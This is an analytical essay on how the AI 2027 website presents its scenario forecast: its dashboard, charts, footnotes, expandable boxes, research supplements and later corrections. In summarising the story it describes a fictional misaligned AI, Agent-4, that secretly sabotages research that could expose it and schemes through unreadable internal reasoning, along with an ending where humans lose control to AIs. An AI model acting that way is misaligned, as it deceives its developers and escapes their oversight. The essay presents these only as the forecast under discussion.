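# How the AI 2027 website presents a forecast and its evidence

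## What AI 2027 is and how the website was made

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a dated story. It opens in mid-2025, moves forward by seasons and then month by month, and ends after machines have overtaken people at every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in April 2025 as its first major release, on a website made for it. Daniel Kokotajlo set up the nonprofit after leaving the AI company OpenAI in 2024. The authors expect superhuman AI to change the world over the next decade more than the Industrial Revolution did, and they call the scenario their best guess at how that might look.

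The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI, with its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research, and each model helps to make a stronger successor. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) for DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, which means it can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and progress is about fifty times the pace it would have without AI help. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to instill, and it quietly sabotages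 research that might expose this. The safety team finds suggestive evidence but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings: humans lose control to the AIs in the "race" ending, where the committee keeps using Agent-4, and stay in charge in the "slowdown" ending, where it holds back.

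Even the second ending is not very optimistic. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the text, summarized the project's expectations in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He wrote that misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. If developers succeed in aligning it, power falls by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

### One story out of many

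*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, which describes one concrete sequence of dated events chosen from many possible ones. Forecasters more often give a probability for a single event, such as a 40 percent chance that a machine passes a particular test by 2030. A scenario has no such probability for the whole sequence, which is almost certain to be wrong somewhere because each added detail could turn out otherwise. The AI Futures Project concedes this, calling the task impossible and comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war that starts in 2027.

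Readers therefore need to know where the chosen story sits among the alternatives, and the year in the title is a poor guide. It is a modal year, the single most likely one. Many readers would take it for a median year, the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

| Year | Chance the event happens in that year | Chance it has happened by the end of that year |
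| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 18% | 53% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35%, spread over many years | – |

The most likely single year is 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The cumulative probability first passes 50 percent in 2028, so 2028 is the median. Someone with these beliefs can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is a 65 percent chance that the event will not happen by the end of 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because an invention can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today.

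Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway phase in which AI improves AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project in the summer of 2024 and its release, but his mode did not change. The team kept the story in 2027 for that reason, and also because it "would be annoying to change." Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning there would be about a one in five chance of events moving that quickly or faster.

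He explained all this on his blog at the time of release. The authors added a plain statement of it to the site's front page more than seven months later, on November 22, 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings." The starting date is modal, but the AI Futures Project describes the pace within 2027 as roughly its median guess. That pace covers the progress from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that outperforms everyone at everything. The project thinks this progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

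### Who did what

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits four people with writing the content of the scenario and both endings. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting tournament. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, who was then finishing a master's in computer science at Harvard, specializes in forecasting AI chip production and use. Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, gave feedback throughout and helped build the website.

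Alexander, a volunteer, then rewrote their material "in an engaging style." A joke in the credits is that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are the authors'. He joined in October 2024 and took no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing. His fame still made him look more central than he was, especially after he and Kokotajlo promoted the release on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In a later post, which survives on an archive page titled *AI Futures Project*, he stressed that he was not an employee and only rewrote some of the drafts, and said he would stop writing for the project's blog to make this clearer.

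Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold built the website at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong. According to Habryka's fundraising post, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025), Lightcone received around $100,000, which was less than the salaries for the time it spent. He gave Lightcone about 30 percent of the credit for the project's impact and the writers 70 percent, while the writers estimated Lightcone's share at closer to 15 percent. Both estimates are guesses by interested parties, but even the lower one is a large share for laying out the page.

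The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts for the research on timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI improves once it can automate coding) and company revenue. The AI Futures Project credits four FutureSearch forecasters by name. Nikola Jurkovic co-authored the timelines forecast, and David Abecassis contributed early ideas and wrote an alternative branch of the story.

### How they wrote it

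The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The result was the race ending, which the site colors red.

The AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown ending after the first one, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The authors went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely lead to humans remaining in control. This ending took several more attempts. They had reached the first ending by asking what would happen next, but for the slowdown ending they chose the kind of outcome first, although the two look like equal alternatives to a reader choosing between them on the page. A box near the fork covers part of this, explaining that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation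 and that the authors disapprove of many of the choices in both branches, though they prefer slowing down to racing.

About 25 tabletop exercises, role-play sessions like those armed forces use to rehearse a crisis, informed the drafts. The AI Futures Project's version lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments never realize what is happening, sometimes someone invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated to world war.

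The exercises could help the authors with the later half of the story, where the outcome depends on how people under pressure react to one another. They could do little for the first half, because every session assumes that a superhuman coder exists by early 2027, the part of the forecast that outsiders have disputed most. The authors start there because they think it is the last point in the story where their prediction is close to robust.

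Criticism of the earlier part had to come from people who read the drafts, which circulated widely as shared documents before publication. The front page gives the number of readers as over 100, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and in technical work. The credits page says "hundreds," and its counts of the exercises, "more than a dozen" in one place and "over 30" in another, also do not quite match the front page. The higher figure may include sessions held after the scenario was finished. By any of these counts, the scenario received an unusual amount of review for online writing. The reviewers who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic about current AI. Bengio recommended the scenario on the front page while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. The listed reviewers read a draft and sent comments, but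 they did not necessarily believe the forecast.

### Why so concrete

The AI Futures Project complains that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague," and it tried to be as concrete and quantitative as it could. It gives two main reasons. First, filling in the whole picture makes forecasters notice questions and connections they would miss if they made only a general statement, and sometimes shows that a possibility is more or less likely than it seemed. Second, if both the prediction and its critics' disagreements are specific, people can check years later who was right.

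The second reason depends on critics being equally specific, so the authors offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario.

The authors gave specific guesses even where they trusted them least. For the part of the story set in October 2027, they had to describe the strategy of machines more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They could have written only that such a system would find some way to win, but they thought this would lose much of the project's value.

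Alexander said he hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible," or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. This differs slightly from the front page, which states the goal as predictive accuracy and says the story is not an exhortation. The two aims can coexist, but they call for different design choices, because vivid detail helps a timeline feel plausible whether or not it is right.

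### The 2021 predecessor

Kokotajlo had tried the method before, alone and without a designer, in his blog post *What 2026 looks like*. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, under the longer title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He wrote it for a workshop on vignettes, which are short imagined histories of the future. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued from there. He argued that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has in mind, whereas real events unfold forwards and aren't arranged to make a point. By that standard, the race ending of *AI 2027* follows the method more closely than the other ending does. He admitted to making "a bunch of stuff up" to get the detail he wanted, and he expected the world to depart from his account quickly.

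The post is plain text, with a heading for each year, paragraphs and footnotes. Its many numbers, such as a largest training run of about 5×10^25 operations in 2024, appear within sentences, so a reader has to search the text to follow one quantity from year to year. Kokotajlo added corrections within the text as bracketed notes marked "EDIT". He had meant to continue to the arrival of far more capable AI but stopped at 2026, and *AI 2027* is the sequel.

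The post also gave the sequel much of its authority. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in writing), sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander also listed its mistakes. The post expected the export controls in 2024, but they came in late 2022. AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than the post predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda it expected had not appeared. Kokotajlo has since reviewed the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The record is good for a forecast made in 2021, but it is one person's record on one essay, and it covers the years before AI was supposed to transform its own development.

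### The website and its copies

*AI 2027* circulated in 2025 as a website, a PDF and copies on internet forums. Kokotajlo posted the first half of the story on LessWrong, and a reader named Manuel posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission. Both posts included Kokotajlo's advice: "You really should go read it on the website instead of here." He cited the website's dashboard, whose figures change as the reader scrolls.

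The copies also differ from the site because the authors have kept editing the site. In Manuel's copy, the US Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain in the story's late 2026, while on the AI Futures Project's site it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" that contracting. The change is small, but anyone judging the forecast against events should check which wording they have.

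Neither Lightcone nor the authors seem to have explained publicly why they chose this design. Their case for concreteness explains why there were numbers to show, but not why the numbers should move as the reader scrolls, or how they decided what belonged in a footnote and what in a box. Habryka comes closest in an appeal for donations, where he credits the design and branding with much of the project's reach, but there he is a designer judging the result.

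The story runs as continuous text under dated headings until October 2027, where the reader picks an ending. The dashboard, the panel of figures that Kokotajlo recommended, updates beside the text as the reader scrolls. Superscript numbers link to footnotes, and titled boxes between paragraphs expand on a click to explain a concept or defend a forecast. A research section, linked from the top of the site, contains five supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security.

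## The dashboard and charts beside the story

The dashboard sits to the right of the text and shows the state of the story's world on a single date. It covers money, computing power, the number and speed of AI copies, the AIs' skill levels and public opinion. As the reader scrolls, the date moves forward and the figures update.

Some of the same quantities appear in the story's text and footnotes, and others in the authors' later posts. Three of them develop like this:

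| Quantity | Earlier | Later | Later still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | 1.5 in early 2026 | 4 in March 2027 | 50 in September 2027 |
| Copies of OpenBrain's best AI | 200,000 at 30 times human speed in March 2027 | 250,000 in June 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed in September 2027 |
| OpenBrain's market value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $1 trillion by the end of 2025 | $2.5 trillion in 2026 |

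The AI Futures Project defines a multiplier of 1.5 as making as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes gains from adding computing power, which the project thinks account for about half of AI progress. The multiplier of 10 in June 2027 therefore means that AI progress as a whole is only about five times faster.

A PDF can't update as the reader scrolls. According to its introduction, the AI Futures Project's PDF edition instead has a small chart in the right margin at the start of every chapter, and the website explains what the numbers mean. Chapters set in 2027 cover one month each, but earlier chapters cover several, so PDF readers get only five updates for the first year and a half.

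### The charts in the text

Other charts appear between the paragraphs and do not change. The chapter on late 2025 compares the computation used to train three models, counted in FLOP (individual additions and multiplications). GPT-3 took 3×10^23, GPT-4 took 2×10^25 and the fictional Agent-1 takes 4×10^27, which is 200 times as much as GPT-4. The chart is consistent, but the paragraph below it wrongly describes a future training run of 10^28 FLOP as "a thousand times more than GPT-4," when the ratio is 500. A ratio of a thousand would fit 2×10^28 FLOP, the figure given for Agent-2 in the site's compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

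In the chapter on the theft of Agent-2, a chart shows China moving its AI chips into one heavily guarded zone, which holds 40 percent of them by February 2027 and 70 percent by the end of the year. Another chart compares how OpenBrain divides its computing power in 2024 and 2027. In Dean's table, the share used for research experiments rises from 4 percent to 35 percent by the last quarter of 2027, while the share used to serve customers falls from 33 percent to 13 percent.

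The most technical chart, in the story's June 2027 section, plots the number of AI copies against their speed. The same chips can run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. Memory limits how many copies fit, and communication between chips limits how fast each can run. Dean calculated two extremes for 1,000 of the specialized chips he expects in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies producing 45 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second each, or 1,000 copies producing 1,350 each. He then drew curves between such extremes. The story's 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed are one of many possible combinations. Dean's table lists 300,000 somewhat slower copies for the same quarter.

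### Checking "Key metrics 2026"

The chapter on late 2026 has a chart of seven figures titled "Key metrics 2026." In the chart's forecast, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in the year and spends $40 billion on compute. AI draws 38 gigawatts of power worldwide at its peak, 6 of them for OpenBrain. In the United States, AI takes 33 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent of the 1.34 terawatts that all the country's power plants could produce at once. AI's share of the electricity people actually use would be higher, because power plants average much less than their full capacity while data centers run day and night.

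The $1 trillion figure for "global AI capex" is more likely to mislead. Capital expenditure usually means what companies spend on buildings and equipment in a year, but the line under the figure defines it as the cost of owning all the AI hardware in use, which includes chips from earlier years. Readers can rebuild the sum from Dean's table. Multiplying each year's chip production by the cost per chip gives about $100 billion for 2023, $200 billion for 2024, $275 billion for 2025 and $500 billion for 2026, a total of just under $1.1 trillion. Dean puts spending in 2026 alone at $600 billion, including the data centers around the chips.

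Dean's figures for OpenBrain's compute costs match the chart, but two of his other figures don't. He puts global AI power in 2026 at 29 gigawatts, about a quarter less than the chart, and the leading company's revenue at $45 billion, $10 billion more than the chart.

The chart's revenue figure fits the rest of the story better than the supplement's does. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the leading company's annualized revenue in the scenario as $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion in 2026. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company earns much less over the calendar year than its December rate suggests. If the rate grows by a steady percentage from $18 billion to $55 billion over the year, the year's total is (55 − 18) / ln(55/18), or about $33 billion. That is close to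 the chart's $35 billion, and Dean's $45 billion looks more like a rate from late in the year.

### Where the numbers come from

The figures for computing power and electricity are based on Dean's supplement, which calculates them by multiplying estimates. Each year, chips improve 1.35-fold and factories make about 1.65 times as many, so the world's AI computing power grows about 2.25-fold. The leading company's share of that power grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own computing power grows about 3.4-fold. Each factor is a single best estimate without a range, even though errors in the factors would also multiply.

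Dean calls the sections on chip production and industry finances "uncertain but informed," but he calls the section on how OpenBrain divides its computing power "a best guess not an informed forecast." The story's allocation chart relies on that last section without repeating that caveat. Dean also warns that the financial projections depend heavily on AI improving as fast as it does in the story. The revenue figures are therefore not separate evidence that it will.

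For revenue, AI 2027 also draws on work by FutureSearch, the company that supplied some of the site's forecasts. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2027, as the scenario requires. Two thirds of the money would have to come from AI agents, a business that would grow 125-fold from half a billion dollars in about two years. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is. In May 2025, FutureSearch forecast that OpenAI's actual revenue would be $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80 percent interval of $11 billion to $70 billion (FutureSearch, 2025). The scenario's $100 billion is well above that range.

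In a forum discussion, Dean, posting as romeo, responded to doubts about the revenue figures by explaining that OpenBrain stands for whichever AI company is ahead, so its revenue is roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals. He added that anyone who accepts the story's AI capabilities should expect them to earn a great deal. If those capabilities arrived, he thought even $140 billion in 2027 might be too low, but he agreed that $140 billion would be a poor median forecast for the real world.

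The skill levels and the opinion polls are the authors' judgment. In the same discussion, Dean agreed with a reader that some early skill ratings, apparently the dashboard's, ignored long tasks, and he lowered them to below the level of a human professional until December 2025. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's net approval in July 2027 at −35 percent, with 25 percent approving, 60 percent disapproving and 15 percent unsure. The authors started from one real figure, OpenAI's net approval, which they put at −24 in the spring of 2025. The rest is a guess about how people will react to losing their jobs. These guesses appear beside figures derived from chip shipments, in the same format, and neither kind has ranges.

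### The argument over precision

In the Hacker News discussion of the AI Futures Project's site in April 2025, a reader called infecto dismissed the numbers on the right as "purely a distraction because entirely fiction." Another reader, ddp26, answering a different complaint, pointed out that the forecasts in the research section are distributions, so anyone can compare their 10th and 90th percentiles. That is a good answer for the dates at which AI reaches each milestone, but not for the dollars and gigawatts, which are single numbers in the compute supplement too.

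The authors defend exact numbers on the grounds that people can score them and argue with them. In an early exchange, for example, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated how upset the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project stood by its forecast that only 4 percent of people will name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. It argued that the most frightening capabilities would stay secret, and that this poll barely moves even for problems that worry many people. Climate change had received 1 percent the month before. Anyone who expects AI to get more than 4 percent has to believe that it will concern people over four times as much as climate change does now.

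Here the number turned a loose disagreement about the public mood into one about a poll that Gallup will publish, as the authors wanted. But the forecast is less exact than it looks. In the story, 20 percent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem in October 2027, after the whistleblower's leak, so the 4 percent must apply to earlier in the year. The forecast also has no range, so it's unclear whether a result of 7 percent would support or contradict it.

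### The 2026 figures against events

In February 2026, the authors published grades for their 2025 predictions. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and put overall progress at roughly 65 percent of that pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion annualized for OpenAI against a forecast of $18 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the same $20 billion figure from OpenAI's chief financial officer.

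The chart's $35 billion for 2026 is a calendar-year total, so it should be compared with the sum of OpenAI's quarterly revenue. Sacra's market-research profile *OpenAI* reports revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. It also reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $40 billion in July, which implies about $10 billion for the third quarter. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* puts annualized revenue near $50 billion, which would mean about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter. The four quarters add up to about $35 billion, which matches the chart.

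Dean defines OpenBrain's revenue as roughly the highest among the leading companies, though, so OpenAI's total is only a minimum. If a rival such as Anthropic earns more in 2026, the chart's figure is too low. Either way, FutureSearch's more cautious forecast was too low, since OpenAI reached $40 billion in annualized revenue almost a year before FutureSearch had expected $39 billion.

How accurate the revenue forecast looks depends on which company and figure are used to check it. In February 2026, traders in the Manifold betting market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave OpenBrain a 70 percent chance of reaching $45 billion in 2026 revenue, the number in Dean's table. If OpenAI stands in for OpenBrain, the chart is about right but the bet fails. The bet succeeds only if a rival earns at least $45 billion, in which case the chart is well off.

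The chart's figures for compute costs and power are also close to those for real companies. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a quarter more than the chart shows for OpenBrain. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, compared with 6 in the chart. These are plans and forecasts, not final results, but they cover the same year and the same kind of quantity as the chart.

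The scenario did worse on market value. It has the leading company at $2.5 trillion in 2026, while Sacra lists OpenAI at half that. Training compute is harder to judge because companies rarely disclose it. In the story, a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP exists by late 2025. In February 2026, the authors' best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but they said they were extremely uncertain.

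## Footnotes, expandable boxes and research supplements

The dashboard and charts show figures without the reasoning behind them, which readers can find outside the main story in the footnotes, expandable boxes and research supplements. A box opens in the middle of a chapter and can run from a few paragraphs to several pages. Some boxes link to a supplement, and the supplements have appendices, footnotes and links to simulation code. All of this material is optional. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), host Daniel Filan described a story that people read first, with numerical forecasts for anyone who clicks through to the appendices.

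Before the story splits in October 2027, its footnote numbers run to 99 and it has 13 boxes. Neither count includes the endings. The chapter on September 2027, when Agent-4 starts working against OpenBrain, has 21 footnotes, while June and July have two each. The boxes sort roughly like this:

| Main job | Boxes |
| --- | --- |
| Explaining a concept | How companies train AI; the AI R&D progress multiplier; neuralese; iterated distillation and amplification (a way for a model to learn from its own best work) |
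| Filling in the story | The theft of Agent-2; the plan for aligning Agent-3; managing a corporation of AIs; how the AIs' goals change over time |
| Defending a forecast | Why a superhuman coder arrives in early 2027; how quickly AI improves after that |
| Admitting uncertainty or limits | Uncertainty after 2026; uncertainty after October 2027; why the slowdown ending is not a recommendation |

Only two of the 13 boxes exist mainly to defend a forecast, but others do so in passing. The box on neuralese first explains that a language model can carry a long chain of reasoning forward only by writing it down in tokens, each holding about 17 bits. Neuralese would instead let it pass on thousands of numbers at a time, in a form humans could not read. As far as the authors know, no leading company has used neuralese in its best models, because it makes training less efficient. They then explain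 why they expect the trade-off to look better by April 2027.

AI 2027 ends the box by considering that its prediction could be wrong. If the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic." That is a large concession, because Agent-4's scheming depends heavily on nobody being able to read its thoughts, but only readers who open the box and read to the end will see it.

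In the box on the AIs' goals, the authors describe one specific guess about what Agent-4 wants and write that they are very uncertain. Lifland told AXRP that the team had given that guess maybe a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. He couldn't remember the exact figure, but thought any exact goal would be unlikely.

The titles of the boxes about uncertainty give the main point, so readers can get it without opening them. "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026" appears just before the 2027 chapters, where the authors stop extending straight trend lines and start guessing how much AI will speed up its own development.

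The longest arguments are in the five supplements. On AI Futures Project's *Research* page, each supplement has a short entry that starts with a prediction from the story. For timelines, takeoff and security, the authors promise only to show that the prediction is plausible. The takeoff entry puts generally superintelligent AI in 2028, while the story's race ending puts it in December 2027. The 2028 date fits the supplement's own median of April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

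### Following "50% faster" down

In the chapter on early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress "50% faster" than it would without AI assistants. The box just below expresses this as an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it does not measure how fast AIs write code.

The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but only until research reached its limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

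The box refers readers to the takeoff supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which compares two hypothetical versions of the leading company. One uses AI to speed up algorithmic research, and the other is not allowed to. Neither is allowed to add much computing power. The multiplier is the first version's research speed divided by the second's.

In the small print, "without AI" means only without help from AIs newer than 2024. OpenBrain may still run experiments on AIs and use them to generate training data. The comparison also assumes the staff OpenBrain would have had if hiring had continued on trend, regardless of its actual staff at the time.

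The supplement's estimates begin with the superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose and interpret them. They therefore estimate how much each effect of cheap, fast coding would change the overall speed of research:

| Effect | Change in research speed |
| --- | --- |
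| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

Multiplying the geometric midpoints (2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89) gives about 5.8, the result they also report. They round it down to 5 and stress that it is "just a guess."

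For the next milestone, an AI that does all AI research as well as the best human but much faster, a similar list gives a multiplier of 417. The Takeoff Forecast rejects this figure because it "feels too high", though it used the same method to get the multiplier of 5 for the previous milestone. It settles on 25 instead, based on two other methods that gave 26 and 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both results include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and that factor comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The later multipliers, 250 and 2,000, extend those friends' answers to AIs far better than any human researcher. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches a million in 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they "did not put much effort into estimating" how high it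 would go, because the story would be much the same if it stopped at a thousand.

None of this supports the original 50 percent figure. The takeoff supplement starts about a year later, so a reader who follows the link learns what a multiplier of 1.5 means but not why the authors chose it.

The nearest thing to a defense is in the timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, which the box does not mention. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) consider AIs that match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks. They thought such AIs could arrive in 2026. Jurkovic expected them to make algorithmic progress 5 to 60 percent faster, and Lifland roughly agreed. The story's figure is near the top of that range, whose geometric midpoint is about 17 percent. They also work through a case in which researchers become 50 percent more productive but algorithmic progress speeds up by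 only 15 percent, because experiments still need computing power.

The superhuman coder's multiplier also differs between layers. It is 4 in the story and 5 in the takeoff supplement, while in the timelines supplement Jurkovic's median is 5.5 and Lifland's is 8.5. This spread is not surprising with estimates this rough, but someone who reads only the story sees only the 4.

A coding error in the timelines simulation made the early speedups too large. For a speedup multiplier that started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5, the authors meant the halfway value to be 1.87, but their code produced 3.06. They disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

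### The superhuman coder box

The box "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027" defends the date on which the rest of the story depends. It uses measurements by METR, a research organization that tests how long a task AIs can complete. The box argues that if this length kept growing at an increasing rate, AIs in March 2027 could do software tasks that take skilled humans years, with 80 percent reliability. A graph shows a curve rising through METR's measurements to that point.

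In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal checked the graph against the supplement and its code. One data point was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15, and two early AI models were missing, which left readers with less history to judge the curve by. The forecasting model had not generated the curve. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon took 15 percent less time than the one before, but the forecasting model used 10 percent.

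The difference between 10 and 15 percent has a large effect on the projected time horizon. Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes in March 2025 and first doubles in four months, the recent pace given in the box. If each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 100 working hours by March 2027. At 15 percent, it reaches about 4,600 hours, or more than two working years. Only the 15 percent result matches the text of the box. The full model adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, so it can reach longer horizons than this simple calculation, but a reader couldn't have learned that from the graph.

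titotal had a deeper objection to the shape of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time, then even infinitely many of them fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a fraction of a second. Lifland and Jurkovic had given this kind of growth only a 40 to 45 percent chance. In a later clarification, Lifland argued that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower that chance, because the case for accelerating growth is stronger for long tasks. That answers the extreme example, but it also means that much of the forecast depends on a judgment that the curve does not display.

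Lifland agreed that the graph did not closely represent what the model typically produced, apologized, and conceded that the team should have prioritized matching the model more precisely. The project paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and put the chance at about 25 to 40 percent in his revised models.

He was right that the graph's errors did not affect the simulation, which never used the graph. But the graph was one click from the story and the simulation was in a separate document, so most people who looked for evidence probably relied on the graph.

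A chart in the timelines supplement caused a similar dispute. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, and it reached their target score in 2026. The simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges instead of this curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal objected that the fit was only for display, then partly retracted this because the forecasters had started from the fit and adjusted it by judgment. A table below the chart gives the ranges, but the chart still makes the input look more like a measured trend than it was.

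The box also omits how far the forecasters disagreed. According to the box, all of them placed 2027 among the most likely years, which is true of their models. But Dan Schwarz explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that he and his colleagues at FutureSearch, who co-authored the supplement, had an overall median of 2033. Jurkovic's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The table at the top of the supplement lists all three medians.

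### Checking the citations

Another complaint is that the cited reports do not always support the site's text. Two cases are easy to check because the supplements describe the same sources in more detail.

In the superhuman coder box, the AI Futures Project cites METR for a time horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The timelines supplement gives a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and a recent doubling time of 3.5 months, which is based on few data points. The box is broadly accurate, and it rounds the recent pace cautiously. But it presents an average for the whole period as a figure for the earlier years and omits the warning about limited data.

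The second case is a worse citation error. A table in the takeoff supplement cites a survey for the claim that researchers would work 40 percent as fast with a tenth of the computing power. The survey was an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and their median answer was 60 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain further down the page that they lowered it to 40 because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. The change made their forecast more conservative. With the survey's median, their estimate of 26 for the fully automated researcher would have been roughly twice as high.

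### Corrections to the live page

The authors have corrected the site by adding dated notes, mostly without rewriting the story. On May 7, 2025, Lifland revised both models in the timelines supplement. The simpler model extends METR's trend, and its median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The other model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The old results remain beside the new ones, and a table lists how many months each change added. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months in the simpler model.

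The superhuman coder box was out of date until July, when AI 2027 added a note at the bottom saying that updates had pushed the median back by 1.5 years. The graph that titotal had criticized stayed up until December, about six months after the criticism. AI 2027 then replaced it, citing a mistake in how the curve had been generated, and added "an actual trajectory from our timelines model." The new graph also included curves for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall medians and newer METR measurements, though the model was not refit to those measurements. That month, both forecasting supplements gained a disclaimer that they rely heavily on intuitive judgment.

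These notes are clear and candid, but someone who reads only the story will miss nearly all of them. The March 2027 chapter still includes the superhuman coder, and the corrections to that date are in a collapsed box or on another page.

The caveat that 2027 was the modal year, not the median, was originally in a footnote. The November 2025 note moved it into the introduction, where readers see it without clicking anything. It is probably the most useful correction on the site because it concerns the year in the title.

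### The later sites

In December 2025 the team released a new forecasting model on a separate website, where visitors can try it out, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). On the AI 2027 site, readers who wanted to see results under different assumptions had to run the code or rely on the few comparisons in the appendix.

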